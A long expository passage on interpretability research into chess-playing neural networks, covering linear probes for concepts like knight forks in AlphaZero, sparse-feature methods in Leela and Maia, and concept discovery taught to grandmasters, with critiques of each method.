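Suppose researchers want to know whether layer 10 of AlphaZero's network carries information about knight forks. They collect thousands of positions and label each one with a concept function, 1 if there is a knight fork and 0 if there isn't. Then they run the network on every position and record the 16,384 activations in layer 10. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

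prediction = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here z is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. A prediction above 0.5 counts as "fork". Training the probe leaves the network as it is and adjusts only w and b, to make this quantity small:

(1/N) Σ (σ(w · z + b) − c)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

N is the number of positions and c is the label, so the first term penalises wrong predictions. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This term, called an L1 penalty, grows as the weights move away from zero, and it leaves most of them at exactly zero. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could easily fit chance patterns in the positions it trained on.

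Finally, the researchers score the probe on positions it did not train on. McGrath and colleagues doubled the share of correct predictions and subtracted one, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. For numerical concepts, such as a lead in material, they left out σ and used r², the share of the variation in the concept that the probe predicts.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) explains that researchers keep probes simple so that they can credit a good score to the network's activations and not to the probe. A linear probe can only draw one flat boundary through the space of possible activations. If it succeeds, the network has put the positions with forks on one side and the rest on the other, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

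High scores can still be misleading when a concept is rare. McGrath and colleagues tested each yes-or-no concept on equal numbers of positions with and without it. Suppose a probe classifies 95% of each kind correctly, for a score of 0.9, and one in fifty positions in real games contains a knight fork. In 1,000 positions from real games, the probe would flag 19 of the 20 with a fork but also 49 without one, so most of the positions it flagged would not contain a fork.

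### Four positions that defeat a linear probe

AlphaZero's input already determines whether there is a fork, so a layer can make that information easier to extract but can't add to it. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted picture, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand. A probe's success on a layer is therefore informative about the network only if the same probe would have failed on the raw board.

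For forks, it would have. Put the white king on b1 and the black king on d3, with White to move, and add a white knight and two black rooks in one of these ways:

| Knight | Rooks | Fork? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c7 | a8 and e8 | Yes |
| g5 | f7 and h7 | Yes |
| c7 | f7 and h7 | No |
| g5 | a8 and e8 | No |

A linear probe on the raw board has one weight for a knight on c7, another for a rook on a8, and so on. Its total for a position is the sum of the weights for the pieces on the board, plus a constant. Together, the two forks contain a knight on c7, a knight on g5 and rooks on a8, e8, f7 and h7, and so do the two positions without a fork. So whatever the weights are, the totals for the two forks must add up to the same number as the totals for the other two positions. But to classify all four correctly, the probe would need a positive total for each fork and a negative total for each of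 the others, and two positive numbers can't have the same sum as two negative ones.

A linear probe can get at most three of the four right, which would score 0.5. On real games it could also do better than guessing, for example by learning that a white knight on c7 often forks something. A score above zero therefore does not prove that anything has computed a fork.

A network needs very little to do better. Give it one unit for each square, with the value

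max(0, 8N + T − 9)

where N is 1 if there is a white knight on the square and 0 otherwise, and T is the number of black kings, queens and rooks a knight's move away. If there is no knight, the sum is at most 8 − 9, so the unit stays at 0. If there is a knight, the sum is T − 1, so the unit is positive only when the knight attacks at least two of these pieces. With the knight on c7 and the rooks on a8 and e8, the unit for c7 is 8 + 2 − 9 = 1. With the rooks on f7 and h7, it is 0. A linear probe can then add up the 64 units and report a fork whenever the total is above 0.5.

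AlphaZero's layers do this kind of arithmetic, and by layer 2 information can travel as far as a knight's move. The network could therefore easily find every geometric fork, though applying McGrath and colleagues' exception for pinned knights would take some extra work.

But like McGrath and colleagues' function, the unit also fires when a queen on d8 can take the knight. To test whether a network separates good forks from bad ones, researchers have to label the two differently. Litman (2026) used a stricter definition of a fork in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, a study that disabled parts of a network instead of probing it. A move counted as a fork only if it captured nothing, attacked both king and queen, and left the forking piece adequately defended. This excludes most blunders, but also every fork of a king and rook. To label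 effective forks in general, researchers would need a strong engine to calculate what each fork wins.

Even a perfect score for geometric forks may not show that the network represents forks, because a linear probe can combine simpler features itself. Suppose a layer has one activation for "a knight attacks the black king" and another for "a knight attacks a black rook", and nothing that connects them. The probe can add the two and classify the position as a fork when both are on. It would do well on real games, where the same knight usually makes both attacks.

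A position with white knights on b6 and d6, a black king on e8 and a black rook on a8 exposes this shortcut. The knight on d6 gives check and the knight on b6 attacks the rook. Black must move the king and White takes the rook, as after a fork, but neither knight attacks both pieces. A probe that only adds up attacks would detect a fork here. The units described above would not, because each counts only the targets of the knight on its own square.

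### What AlphaZero's layers contain, and when

McGrath and colleagues carried out the largest study of this kind. They took 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, computed every concept for every position and removed duplicates. For most concepts they trained the probes on 100,000 positions and used 30,000 more to choose λ and another 30,000 for the final score. They trained a separate probe for each concept on every layer of the network, and repeated this for versions saved over a million steps of training. They used the same positions for every version, so a change in the score had to come from a change in the network.

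The researchers wrote some functions themselves and took other concepts from Stockfish 8, which predates Stockfish's use of a neural network. Its programmers had written formulas for material, piece mobility, king safety and other features, and the program added up the results to evaluate a position. The formula for threats, for example, covers undefended pieces under attack and pawns that can safely advance to attack something more valuable.

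| Concept | Results in AlphaZero |
| --- | --- |
| Stockfish 8's total evaluation | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps on |
| A player can capture the enemy queen | High accuracy, which builds up over the early layers |
| The opponent threatens mate in one | High accuracy, which keeps rising through the network |
| Stockfish 8's threats score | Fairly low, with a peak in an early layer and a sharp drop later |
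| Number of pawns on the bishop's colour | Low everywhere |
| Random numbers | Zero everywhere |

Many concepts were hard to read from any layer until about 32,000 training steps, when the probe scores began to climb quickly. The network's play also improved greatly in this period. When McGrath and colleagues played the version from 32,000 steps against the version from 16,000, the later version won all 100 games. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, looked at games between the two before seeing the probe results and thought the earlier version had only a crude grasp of what the pieces were worth. A second training run produced very similar probe results, so the pattern did not depend on one network's random starting point.

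The result for mate threats is the most relevant to forks. To detect a mate that is threatened but not yet on the board, the network has to compute what the opponent could do with a free move, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that it looks at least one move ahead. Detecting that a knight on b5 could jump to c7 and fork two pieces is the same kind of problem. The paper's fork functions cover only forks already on the board, but a function for "a knight can move to a square where it would fork two pieces" would be easy to write. It would also be closer to the information the policy needs to favour the jump.

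The low score for Stockfish's threats formula is harder to interpret. The network clearly registers some threats, since the probes for queen captures and mates did well. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may weigh threats differently from Stockfish, or that it spreads the information over more activations than a probe with an L1 penalty can use. Agreement with the formula rose during training, then fell as AlphaZero became stronger. If AlphaZero gradually found a better way to assess threats, its agreement with the formula should fall.

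Some of the probes' errors were informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe on layer 10 was furthest from Stockfish's total evaluation. In all 12 positions that the probe rated much better for White than Stockfish did, White could take the black queen. Many of these positions came halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish 8 would normally search to the end of the exchange before evaluating, so its formula could ignore the capture, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for it. The probe was trained to predict Stockfish's evaluation, but its predictions also reflected information in the network that the formula lacked.

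McGrath and colleagues trained separate probes for forks by pawns, knights, bishops and rooks, and plotted the results in an appendix with those for all the other concepts. They don't give the scores for forks or discuss the results in the text. High scores would show that AlphaZero works out what its pieces attack. But because the labels ignore whether a fork wins anything, a network that marked only effective forks would score lower than one that marked every fork.

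Researchers could test whether AlphaZero represents the four kinds of fork in a shared way by training a probe on knight forks and scoring it on pawn forks without further training. If the probe also detected pawn forks, the network would represent both kinds with a common feature that a person could reasonably call "fork", unless the probe had picked up some other shared feature, such as an attack on a rook.

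### Leela, small boards and Stockfish

Other researchers could not check these results directly because they had no access to AlphaZero's network. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), Hammersborg and Strümke repeated the method on an older family of Leela networks with the same 20-layer design as AlphaZero. They tested eight concepts, including mate threats and attacks on the queen, at 12 points in training. Their plots closely resembled AlphaZero's. They did not test forks, but the similarity makes it more likely that the method measures something stable about networks of this type.

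Hammersborg and Strümke's earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), was on a much smaller scale. They trained networks to play on boards of 4×5 and 6×6 squares and, for each of four concepts, took half a million positions from the networks' games. On the 4×5 board, probes could detect early in training which side was ahead in material. They could detect an attack on the enemy queen after about 30 rounds of training and a mating attack after about 50.

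But the probes were never good at detecting whether the player was in check, even though the program drew almost all its games, which is the correct result on that board. Hammersborg and Strümke had expected check to be important, because it rules out most moves. They suspect that check was less useful because such a small board allows few legal moves anyway. A program can therefore play very well even when a probe fails to find a basic concept, so a similar failure with forks would not be enough to conclude that the network can't detect forks.

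Probes of Stockfish's own neural network gave similar results. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed Stockfish 14.1 using 100,000 positions from Leela's training data. They penalized the squares of the probes' weights, which keeps the weights small without forcing them to zero. They compared the network's input with its first hidden layer. They did not probe deeper because, after that layer, this small network sends positions through different layers depending on how many pieces remain.

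Probes read every concept from the old hand-written evaluation more accurately after the network's first layer than from its input. For "winnable", a formula that marks down endgames that are hard to win, the score more than quadrupled. The probes scored poorly on king safety and threats, so the network's activations agreed poorly with the old evaluation's definition of a threat. Yet when Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the old evaluation and the network favoured opposite sides, they thought the network was better at judging threats, including forks, mating attacks and pawns about to become queens.

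Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network can detect forks without search. They may well be right, but they base this on reading through positions by hand and comparing evaluations, not on a probe for forks. They don't report how often the network judged a fork correctly, and a network can evaluate a position correctly for reasons other than detecting the fork.

### Concepts that fade in deeper layers

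Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They probed Ruoss and colleagues' network, which plays without search, for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight, usually deep in enemy territory). The positions came from a published test set of 1,500 that experts had sorted by theme. Probes on the early layers were up to 85% accurate. By layer 15, accuracy was usually between 50% and 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

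Lomasov and colleagues describe the early layers as close to human thinking and the deeper ones as "alien", but the fall may have a more ordinary explanation. This network takes in a position and a candidate move as a string of 79 symbols, each with its own list of activations, and rates the move. Two of the three types of probe read only the activations that the network uses for its rating. In the deeper layers, these activations may mainly represent how good the move is, while information about the centre may no longer be needed or may remain in the activations of the other symbols.

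AlphaZero shows a similar decline for some concepts. McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces) were easiest to read in early layers and much harder to read in later ones. They think the network either uses the information and discards it, or stores it in a way that a linear probe can't read. Discarding information after using it wouldn't be alien, since a player who has decided to fork on c7 also no longer needs to keep in mind every square the knight could reach.

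The third type of probe read the activations for all 79 symbols but did worse than the other two, scoring only 57% to 67% on ordinary chess positions. In principle it could have matched the simpler probes by ignoring every symbol except the one they used, so its low scores must be at least partly due to the probe itself, perhaps because 1,500 positions are too few to train it well. Lomasov and colleagues report no scores for the raw input or for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the 85% in the early layers was due to what the network had learned.

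### Whether the probe does the work

A powerful enough probe can compute the concept by itself. A probe with 64 hidden units could apply the formula max(0, 8N + T − 9) to the raw board and find every knight fork without any chess network. If AlphaZero's activations still contained the placement of the pieces, we would learn nothing about AlphaZero from the probe's success on them.

Restricting researchers to linear probes solves this problem but creates another, since a network may store information in a form that such probes can't read. This happened with a language model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, linear probes for the state of the board had high error rates at first, which suggested that the model stored it in a complicated way. Later researchers succeeded with linear probes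 by testing whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than whether it was black or white. For the same reason, a probe for "White has a fork" could fail when a probe for "the player to move has a fork" would succeed. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by defining their own concepts from the point of view of the player to move, which is also how AlphaZero's input represents the board.

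Probing an untrained network helps show how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself and the network's design. Even with random weights, a network mixes its inputs in thousands of ways, and some of these mixtures may help a probe. On the 6×6 board, Hammersborg and Strümke's probes could detect both material advantage and mate threats before training began. McGrath and colleagues include the untrained network and the raw input in all their plots. For many concepts both scores were low, so most of the later rise must have come from training.

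However, training does not always add a new computation. The difference in material between the two sides is a weighted sum of the input, so an unrestricted linear probe could compute it perfectly from the raw board. McGrath and colleagues' probes could not, because the L1 penalty discouraged using a weight for every piece on every square. Their score rose once the network had gathered the information into fewer activations. For forks, the four positions with the swapped rooks prove that a perfect score requires more than gathering information in this way, but a modest rise in the score might not.

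Researchers also use control tasks, in which they train the probe to predict something meaningless. McGrath and colleagues gave each position a random number, and Hammersborg and Strümke gave each a random label. The probes scored about zero, which is reassuring about the scoring. But no probe could have predicted a random label for a position it had never seen, so we can't tell much from this result about how much a probe can learn on its own.

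A harder control would use a meaningless rule that does apply to new positions. Researchers could give each square a random list of nearby squares, as many as a knight could reach from there, and define a "sham fork" as a position where two valuable enemy pieces stand on squares listed for the knight's square. Sham forks are as complicated as real ones, and the same formula would detect them, but they have no use in chess. If a probe found sham forks in AlphaZero's activations as easily as real ones, its success with real forks would be no evidence that the network had learned about them.

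### Concepts that occur together

A player with a fork is often also giving check, attacking a queen and about to win material. A probe that learned to recognise any of these instead would still classify many forks correctly. Testing it on new positions from the same archive would not reveal the mistake, because these features occur together there too. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a concept from something that reliably accompanies it.

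The best remedy is to test the probe on positions in which the concepts come apart. With a white knight on c7, researchers could move the black king between e8 and f8 and the rook between a8 and b8:

| Black king | Black rook | What the knight attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e8 | a8 | King and rook (a fork) |
| e8 | b8 | King only |
| f8 | a8 | Rook only |
| f8 | b8 | Neither |

A probe that had learned to detect "check" would classify the first two positions as forks, and one that had learned to detect "the knight attacks a rook" would classify the first and third as forks.

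Litman used a program to make edits of this kind to forks of king and queen from human games. The program moved the king to the nearest safe square to remove the check, or changed the other target so that the forking piece no longer attacked a queen. It rejected edits that produced an illegal position or let the opponent capture the forking piece. This yielded 392 knight forks, with versions in which the knight only gives check, only attacks the queen, or attacks two other pieces. Anyone with a probe for forks could test it on such a set.

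Researchers can't edit a position to remove the gain but keep an effective fork, because an effective fork always wins something. They can still compare it with positions where the player wins the same amount in another way, such as by trapping a rook or attacking it and the king with two different knights. If the probe responds equally to all of them, it is detecting a win of material rather than a fork.

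### Forks on unusual squares

Human games contain many more forks on c7 and f7 than on h4. Each square has its own activations in AlphaZero's network, and L1 regularization penalizes the probe for each activation it uses. Training may therefore produce a probe that reads only the activations for a few common squares. McGrath and colleagues describe this problem for queen captures. Even if the network marked every queen in danger, a probe might use only the marks on the squares where queens are most often in danger, and its score would be too low.

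One way to test for a general concept of a fork is to train a probe on forks in one half of the board and score it on forks in the other half, with the probe applying the same weights to every square. An ordinary linear probe has separate weights for each square, and training on the first half would not teach it to use the units in the second. It would therefore fail even if the network had a perfect fork unit on every square. If a probe with shared weights succeeded, that would mean the network marks forks in the same way across the board.

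AlphaZero's design would partly explain that. A convolution applies the same filter at every square, so a unit that detects a fork on c7 has copies for the other squares, apart from differences near the edge. CHREST, the computer model of human players, lacks this advantage because it stores each chunk on particular squares. A Leela transformer can treat squares more individually than AlphaZero, so the test would be more informative for a Leela transformer.

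Lomasov and colleagues tried a different sort of unusual position. They had strong players choose and label 240 positions from Fischer random chess, with its shuffled starting positions. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. With the most successful type of probe, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Fischer random chess |
| --- | --- | --- |
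| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 |
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Open lines | 78.3 | 71.3 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 |

Lomasov and colleagues infer that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts. But the results are still well above chance, and the positions were unfamiliar to both the network and the probe. If the probe had learned to recognise outposts partly from the usual placement of the other pieces, it would do worse in Fischer random chess even if the network represented outposts just as well there. New probes trained only on Fischer random positions should have avoided this problem. Their scores were still low, but they had only 240 positions to learn from.

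Forks would make a cleaner experiment than outposts because a program can label millions of them without experts. Researchers could train a probe on equal numbers of forks from every square, in both kinds of chess, and compare the scores. A large gap would be better evidence that the network's ability to recognize forks depends on familiar surroundings.

### Information the network may not use

A probe can find information that doesn't affect the network's play, because AlphaZero's layers can carry facts about the position forward whether or not later computation uses them. Hammersborg and Strümke make this point about material. Their networks carried information about who had more pieces, which a person would use to predict the winner, but the probes could not show that the networks used it that way.

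McGrath and colleagues tested how Stockfish's concepts relate to AlphaZero's evaluation by trying to predict the value output from a weighted sum of those concepts. Early in training, material was the best predictor. King safety, mobility and threats became much more important from about 32,000 steps, when probes also began to read them well. Imbalance had almost no weight in the final network, and probes could not read it from the last layer either. We would expect these results if the network used king safety, mobility and threats but not imbalance. However, they are correlations, and the value could depend on other things that vary with king safety or threats.

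The Hex study by Lovering and colleagues has the same limitation. To find out whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the network's activations and see whether its moves change.

A probe can also detect only concepts that someone has defined. In AlphaZero, most probe scores stopped rising at about layer 10, halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues take this to mean that their concepts mainly cover what the earlier layers compute, and that the later layers are choosing moves or computing something nobody had written a function for.

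## Finding features and concepts without human labels

Researchers can look for concepts that nobody has defined in advance by finding recurring patterns in the network's activations and then asking what each one means in chess. If one of the patterns tracked forks, this would be better evidence that the network represents them than a successful probe, because nobody would have trained anything to find forks.

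McGrath and colleagues found several interpretable patterns in AlphaZero this way with an older technique, but most recent work uses sparse features.

### Splitting activations into features

BT4, the Leela transformer, has 1,024 activations for each square, and most of them have no obvious meaning on their own. A common explanation is that the network represents far more than 1,024 features by giving each one a direction, which is a particular combination of activations. The directions overlap, but they interfere little with each other as long as only a few are in use at once.

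A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates a list of activations, x, as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Each d is a learned direction of length 1, and b is a constant. Each f is the strength of one feature, which the autoencoder computes from x and which is never negative. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, describe the standard training method, which makes this quantity small on average:

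‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, so most features end up at zero on any one input. A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts the output of one component of a layer from that component's input, so its features describe a step in the computation.

The penalty can produce features that the network does not use. Suppose the network has one direction for "attacks the king" and another for "attacks a rook" on the knight's square, at right angles to each other. If each direction has its own feature, a fork of king and rook activates both at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activations at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If such forks are common, training may produce a fork feature even though the network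 only represents two separate attacks.

The penalty can also split a general concept into narrower features, which researchers call feature splitting. If the network had one direction for forks and another for knights on c7, a single feature for "knight fork on c7" would incur a smaller penalty than using both. Because of these two effects, finding or not finding a fork feature doesn't prove whether the network treats forks as a unit.

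### Reading a feature from its strongest positions

To interpret a feature, researchers run the network on many positions, pick out those where the feature is strongest and describe what they have in common. This description can easily be wrong. Suppose a feature responds to any check by a knight, but more strongly if the knight also attacks something else. Its twenty strongest positions would all contain forks, and a researcher might call it a fork feature although it also responds to ordinary checks. Another feature might respond only to forks of king and queen from c7. Its strongest positions would also all contain forks, but it would not respond to most forks.

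Precision and recall measure these mistakes. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the description, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of fitting cases in which the feature is active, so misses lower it. In chess, a program can calculate both over millions of positions, but nobody can write an exact test for most of what a language model represents.

Karvonen and colleagues used this advantage in 2024 to compare ways of training autoencoders. Their network was a small language model trained on the written moves of 16 million human games, and it never received the board. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on its activations and wrote functions to test for properties such as "there is a knight on f3" and some strategic ones, including pins.

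Karvonen and colleagues' first measure, coverage, is the average score of the features that best match each property. Each score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a feature scores well only if both are high. The second measure, board reconstruction, is how much of the board in new games can be recovered using only features with a precision of at least 0.95. They also found features for tactics, including one that marks an immediate threat by a rook wherever the rook stands.

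Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the measures depend on what researchers choose to look for. Coverage relies on a list of properties, so it shares the main limitation of probes. It also averages over many properties, which hides how well the features match any particular one, such as a fork.

### Fork features in Chessformer

In *Chessformer*, Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on the fourth and fifth layers of Maia-3, their network for predicting human moves. Maia-3 has a separate list of activations for each square, so they could see both the positions and the squares where a feature was active. Some features that made no sense from the positions alone became clear once they looked at the squares.

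Monroe and colleagues report that many features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, and that these features are strongest on the squares involved. For the fork on c7, those squares would be c7, e8 and a8. Knowing where a feature is strongest helps rule out that it responds to something else common in such positions, such as a certain pawn formation. It doesn't rule out that the feature responds to knight checks, since a feature for those could also be strongest on c7 or e8.

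Unlike an ordinary linear probe, the transcoder applies the same weights to every square, so a single feature could mark forks anywhere on the board.

Monroe and colleagues individually describe 40 of the transcoder's reported 8,192 features, the first 20 from each of the two layers. The order is arbitrary, so the 40 are close to a random sample. Two of them concern pins, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop. Another marks squares from which the player's knight could give check. With the knight still on b5 and the black king on e8, this feature should mark both c7 and d6, but the knight would also attack the rook on a8 only from c7.

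None of the 40 descriptions mentions a fork, and Monroe and colleagues could not interpret at least six of the features. The absence of forks is not evidence against their claim, because even if ten of the 8,192 features were for forks, a random sample of 40 would include one only about 5% of the time. But Monroe and colleagues don't describe any individual fork feature, and they don't report precision or recall for any feature. Their fork features could therefore have many false alarms or many misses, like the two imaginary features above.

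### Half a million features in Leela

Lin and colleagues applied similar methods to all 15 layers of BT4, which learned from Leela's games against itself. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a second part, which processes each square separately. They trained a transcoder for the second part and a similar sparse replacement for the attention part. Each replacement has 16,384 features, for a total of 491,520 across the 15 layers. They used a fixed limit of 30 active features per square instead of a penalty.

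Three chess players rated how consistently features responded to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.15 for transcoder features and 3.73 for attention features, but only 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for 21 features and measured how well each feature matched its rule. Five of the results were:

| What the feature is meant to mark | Precision | Recall |
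| --- | --- | --- |
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach (layer 7) | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| A threat of mate in one by the enemy queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The player's rook or queen, about to be lost because of a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The knight feature's perfect precision shows that BT4 can distinguish knight moves from bishop moves, even though one of its attention components seems to mix them up. Features for simple facts generally did better than features for tactics.

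None of the 21 features is for forks. The last one in the table comes closest, but its rule describes skewers, in which a check forces the king to move and exposes a piece behind it. When the feature was active, the rule held about seven times in ten, but the feature was active in only about one in nine of the cases that fit the rule. It would therefore score only 0.20 on Karvonen and colleagues' measure.

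Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to feature splitting, because their rules may cover more than a single feature does. This is plausible, but a wrong description would also lower recall. They could test this by finding the features that respond to the remaining skewers and checking whether the whole group covers most of them.

Some of the rules are also looser than the descriptions they are meant to test. One feature supposedly marks squares where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate, but its rule only requires that they can give check. A high score would therefore not have shown that the feature distinguishes checkmate from check, and even with this looser rule its precision was only 64.5%.

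The 21 features are fewer than one in 20,000 of the total, and Lin and colleagues chose them to illustrate different types. Their results show that some of BT4's features have clear meanings, but not how many do. Neither they nor Monroe and colleagues checked a fork feature for false alarms and misses. This would not be hard, because McGrath and colleagues have written a function for knight forks and Litman has produced matched positions with and without them.

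### Testing a tactical explanation

Lin and colleagues used their features to explain how BT4 handled the position where it gave mate in one a probability of only 28.8%. They found the features that most influenced each candidate move, then altered some of those features and recorded how the probabilities changed.

The queen's mating capture on h7 relies on a white bishop on d3. Three attention features carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues blocked this information, the probability of the mating move fell to 23.4%. A black knight on g7 stops Black's rook on f7 from defending h7. A feature for squares that the rook defends was active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. Both results fit how a chess player would explain the move.

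Lin and colleagues' explanation of why BT4 favoured the mate only after they removed White's pawn from g2 is less convincing. They propose that the pawn makes BT4 treat White's queen as protected and the position as secure, so that it misses the mate. Removing only the g2 activation of a feature that detects the player's own pawns had almost the same effect as removing the pawn, and raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%. This is strong evidence that the network detects the pawn through this feature, but it doesn't show why the pawn matters.

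Part of this explanation depends on a feature for queen exchanges. Removing the pawn feature's activation weakened the exchange feature, but suppressing the exchange feature directly raised the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 from removing the pawn feature. Most of the pawn feature's effect probably depends on something else.

The sparse replacements also leave out part of what the network computes. In the layers where they fit worst, they account for only a little over 60% of the variation in the output of the component they replace. Even a search of all 491,520 features could therefore miss a representation of forks.

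Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for the network's top two moves in each position, and found that the two sets overlapped by only 7% on average. A better test would be to compare a knight fork in one position with a pawn fork in another in the same way, ignoring which squares the features are active on. If the two forks shared more features with each other than with other moves that win material, the network would be representing them as alike in some way beyond the fact that both win material.

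### Concepts from AlphaZero's search

Sparse features come from single positions, but much chess knowledge concerns plans. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for the concepts behind AlphaZero's plans, especially any that human players lack. It defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge", represents it as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, and requires that another player or program can learn and use it. This definition is stricter than the usual one in interpretability, where any function of the position counts as a concept, but it doesn't require the abilities that philosophers such as Evans and Camp associate with having concepts.

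They started with positions from AlphaZero's own games where the final network and an earlier version, 75 Elo points weaker, preferred different moves. In each position they ran the search and compared the line of play that AlphaZero judged best with a clearly worse one. They then looked for a list of weights, v, with the smallest possible sum of absolute values, such that at every step t

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

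Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the better line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the worse line. The score v · z is meant to measure how strongly a position shows the concept, so the better line should score higher throughout. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality. The published conditions are incomplete because setting every entry of v to zero would satisfy them all. To work, the conditions need a further requirement, such as a minimum difference between the two scores.

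Suppose White's knight forks on c7 and wins a rook in the better line, but retreats in the worse one. A direction for forks could satisfy the conditions, but so could one for checks or for attacks on a rook. Schut and colleagues narrowed the choice by adding worse lines that branch off at later moves. A direction could still fit one position and be useless elsewhere, so they applied two filters.

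The researchers first filtered the concepts by teachability. For each concept, they collected other positions in which the same weights satisfied the conditions, and called these prototypes. They then looked for a version of AlphaZero from earlier in training that chose the final network's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the remaining concepts, they trained the earlier version to match the final network's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. It improved more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and in some cases it soon reached a level that had taken self-play up to 250,000 training steps.

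The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network, then extracted a set of basic directions from each group. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions they tried, AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

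The novelty filter measures what happens in human games rather than what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely reach a position where it works. The filters also make the method unsuitable for finding ordinary forks. Fork threats are common in grandmasters' games, and a version of AlphaZero only slightly weaker than the final one must already handle them well, so a direction for forks would probably not have passed the filters.

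### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. Each player spent two hours at home choosing moves in prototype positions, four for each of three or four concepts. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, and two more hours on new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions belonged together.

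An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments showed mistaken reasoning. The scores were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

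Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small for these results. If scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be less than about 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error, but that is much weaker evidence. The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because the 13 results come from only four people.

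Neither version of the paper describes a control group, so the improvement could have causes other than learning the concepts. The players may have learned to expect strange, quiet moves, which would help with any positions chosen because AlphaZero's answer was hard to find. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think players who routinely look for unusual ideas would be less affected. The second set of positions may also have been easier by chance. The player who started with no correct answers gained the most and the player who started with six gained the least, as one would expect if luck affected the first scores.

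A suitable control would show some players AlphaZero's solutions to positions from other concepts and then give everyone the same test. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison when they taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, but not with the grandmasters. The network results are also a reason for caution. Networks trained on one concept's prototypes got better at random positions too, so some of what they learned was not specific to the concept.

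The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the second test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. In one position, AlphaZero's move forced a draw, while other moves also drew but gave the opponent chances to make a mistake. A grandmaster who studied the position objected that "an engine doesn't understand the concept of practical play". Players can understand why AlphaZero prefers a move and still have good reasons to play a different one against a person.

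### Whose concept the players learned

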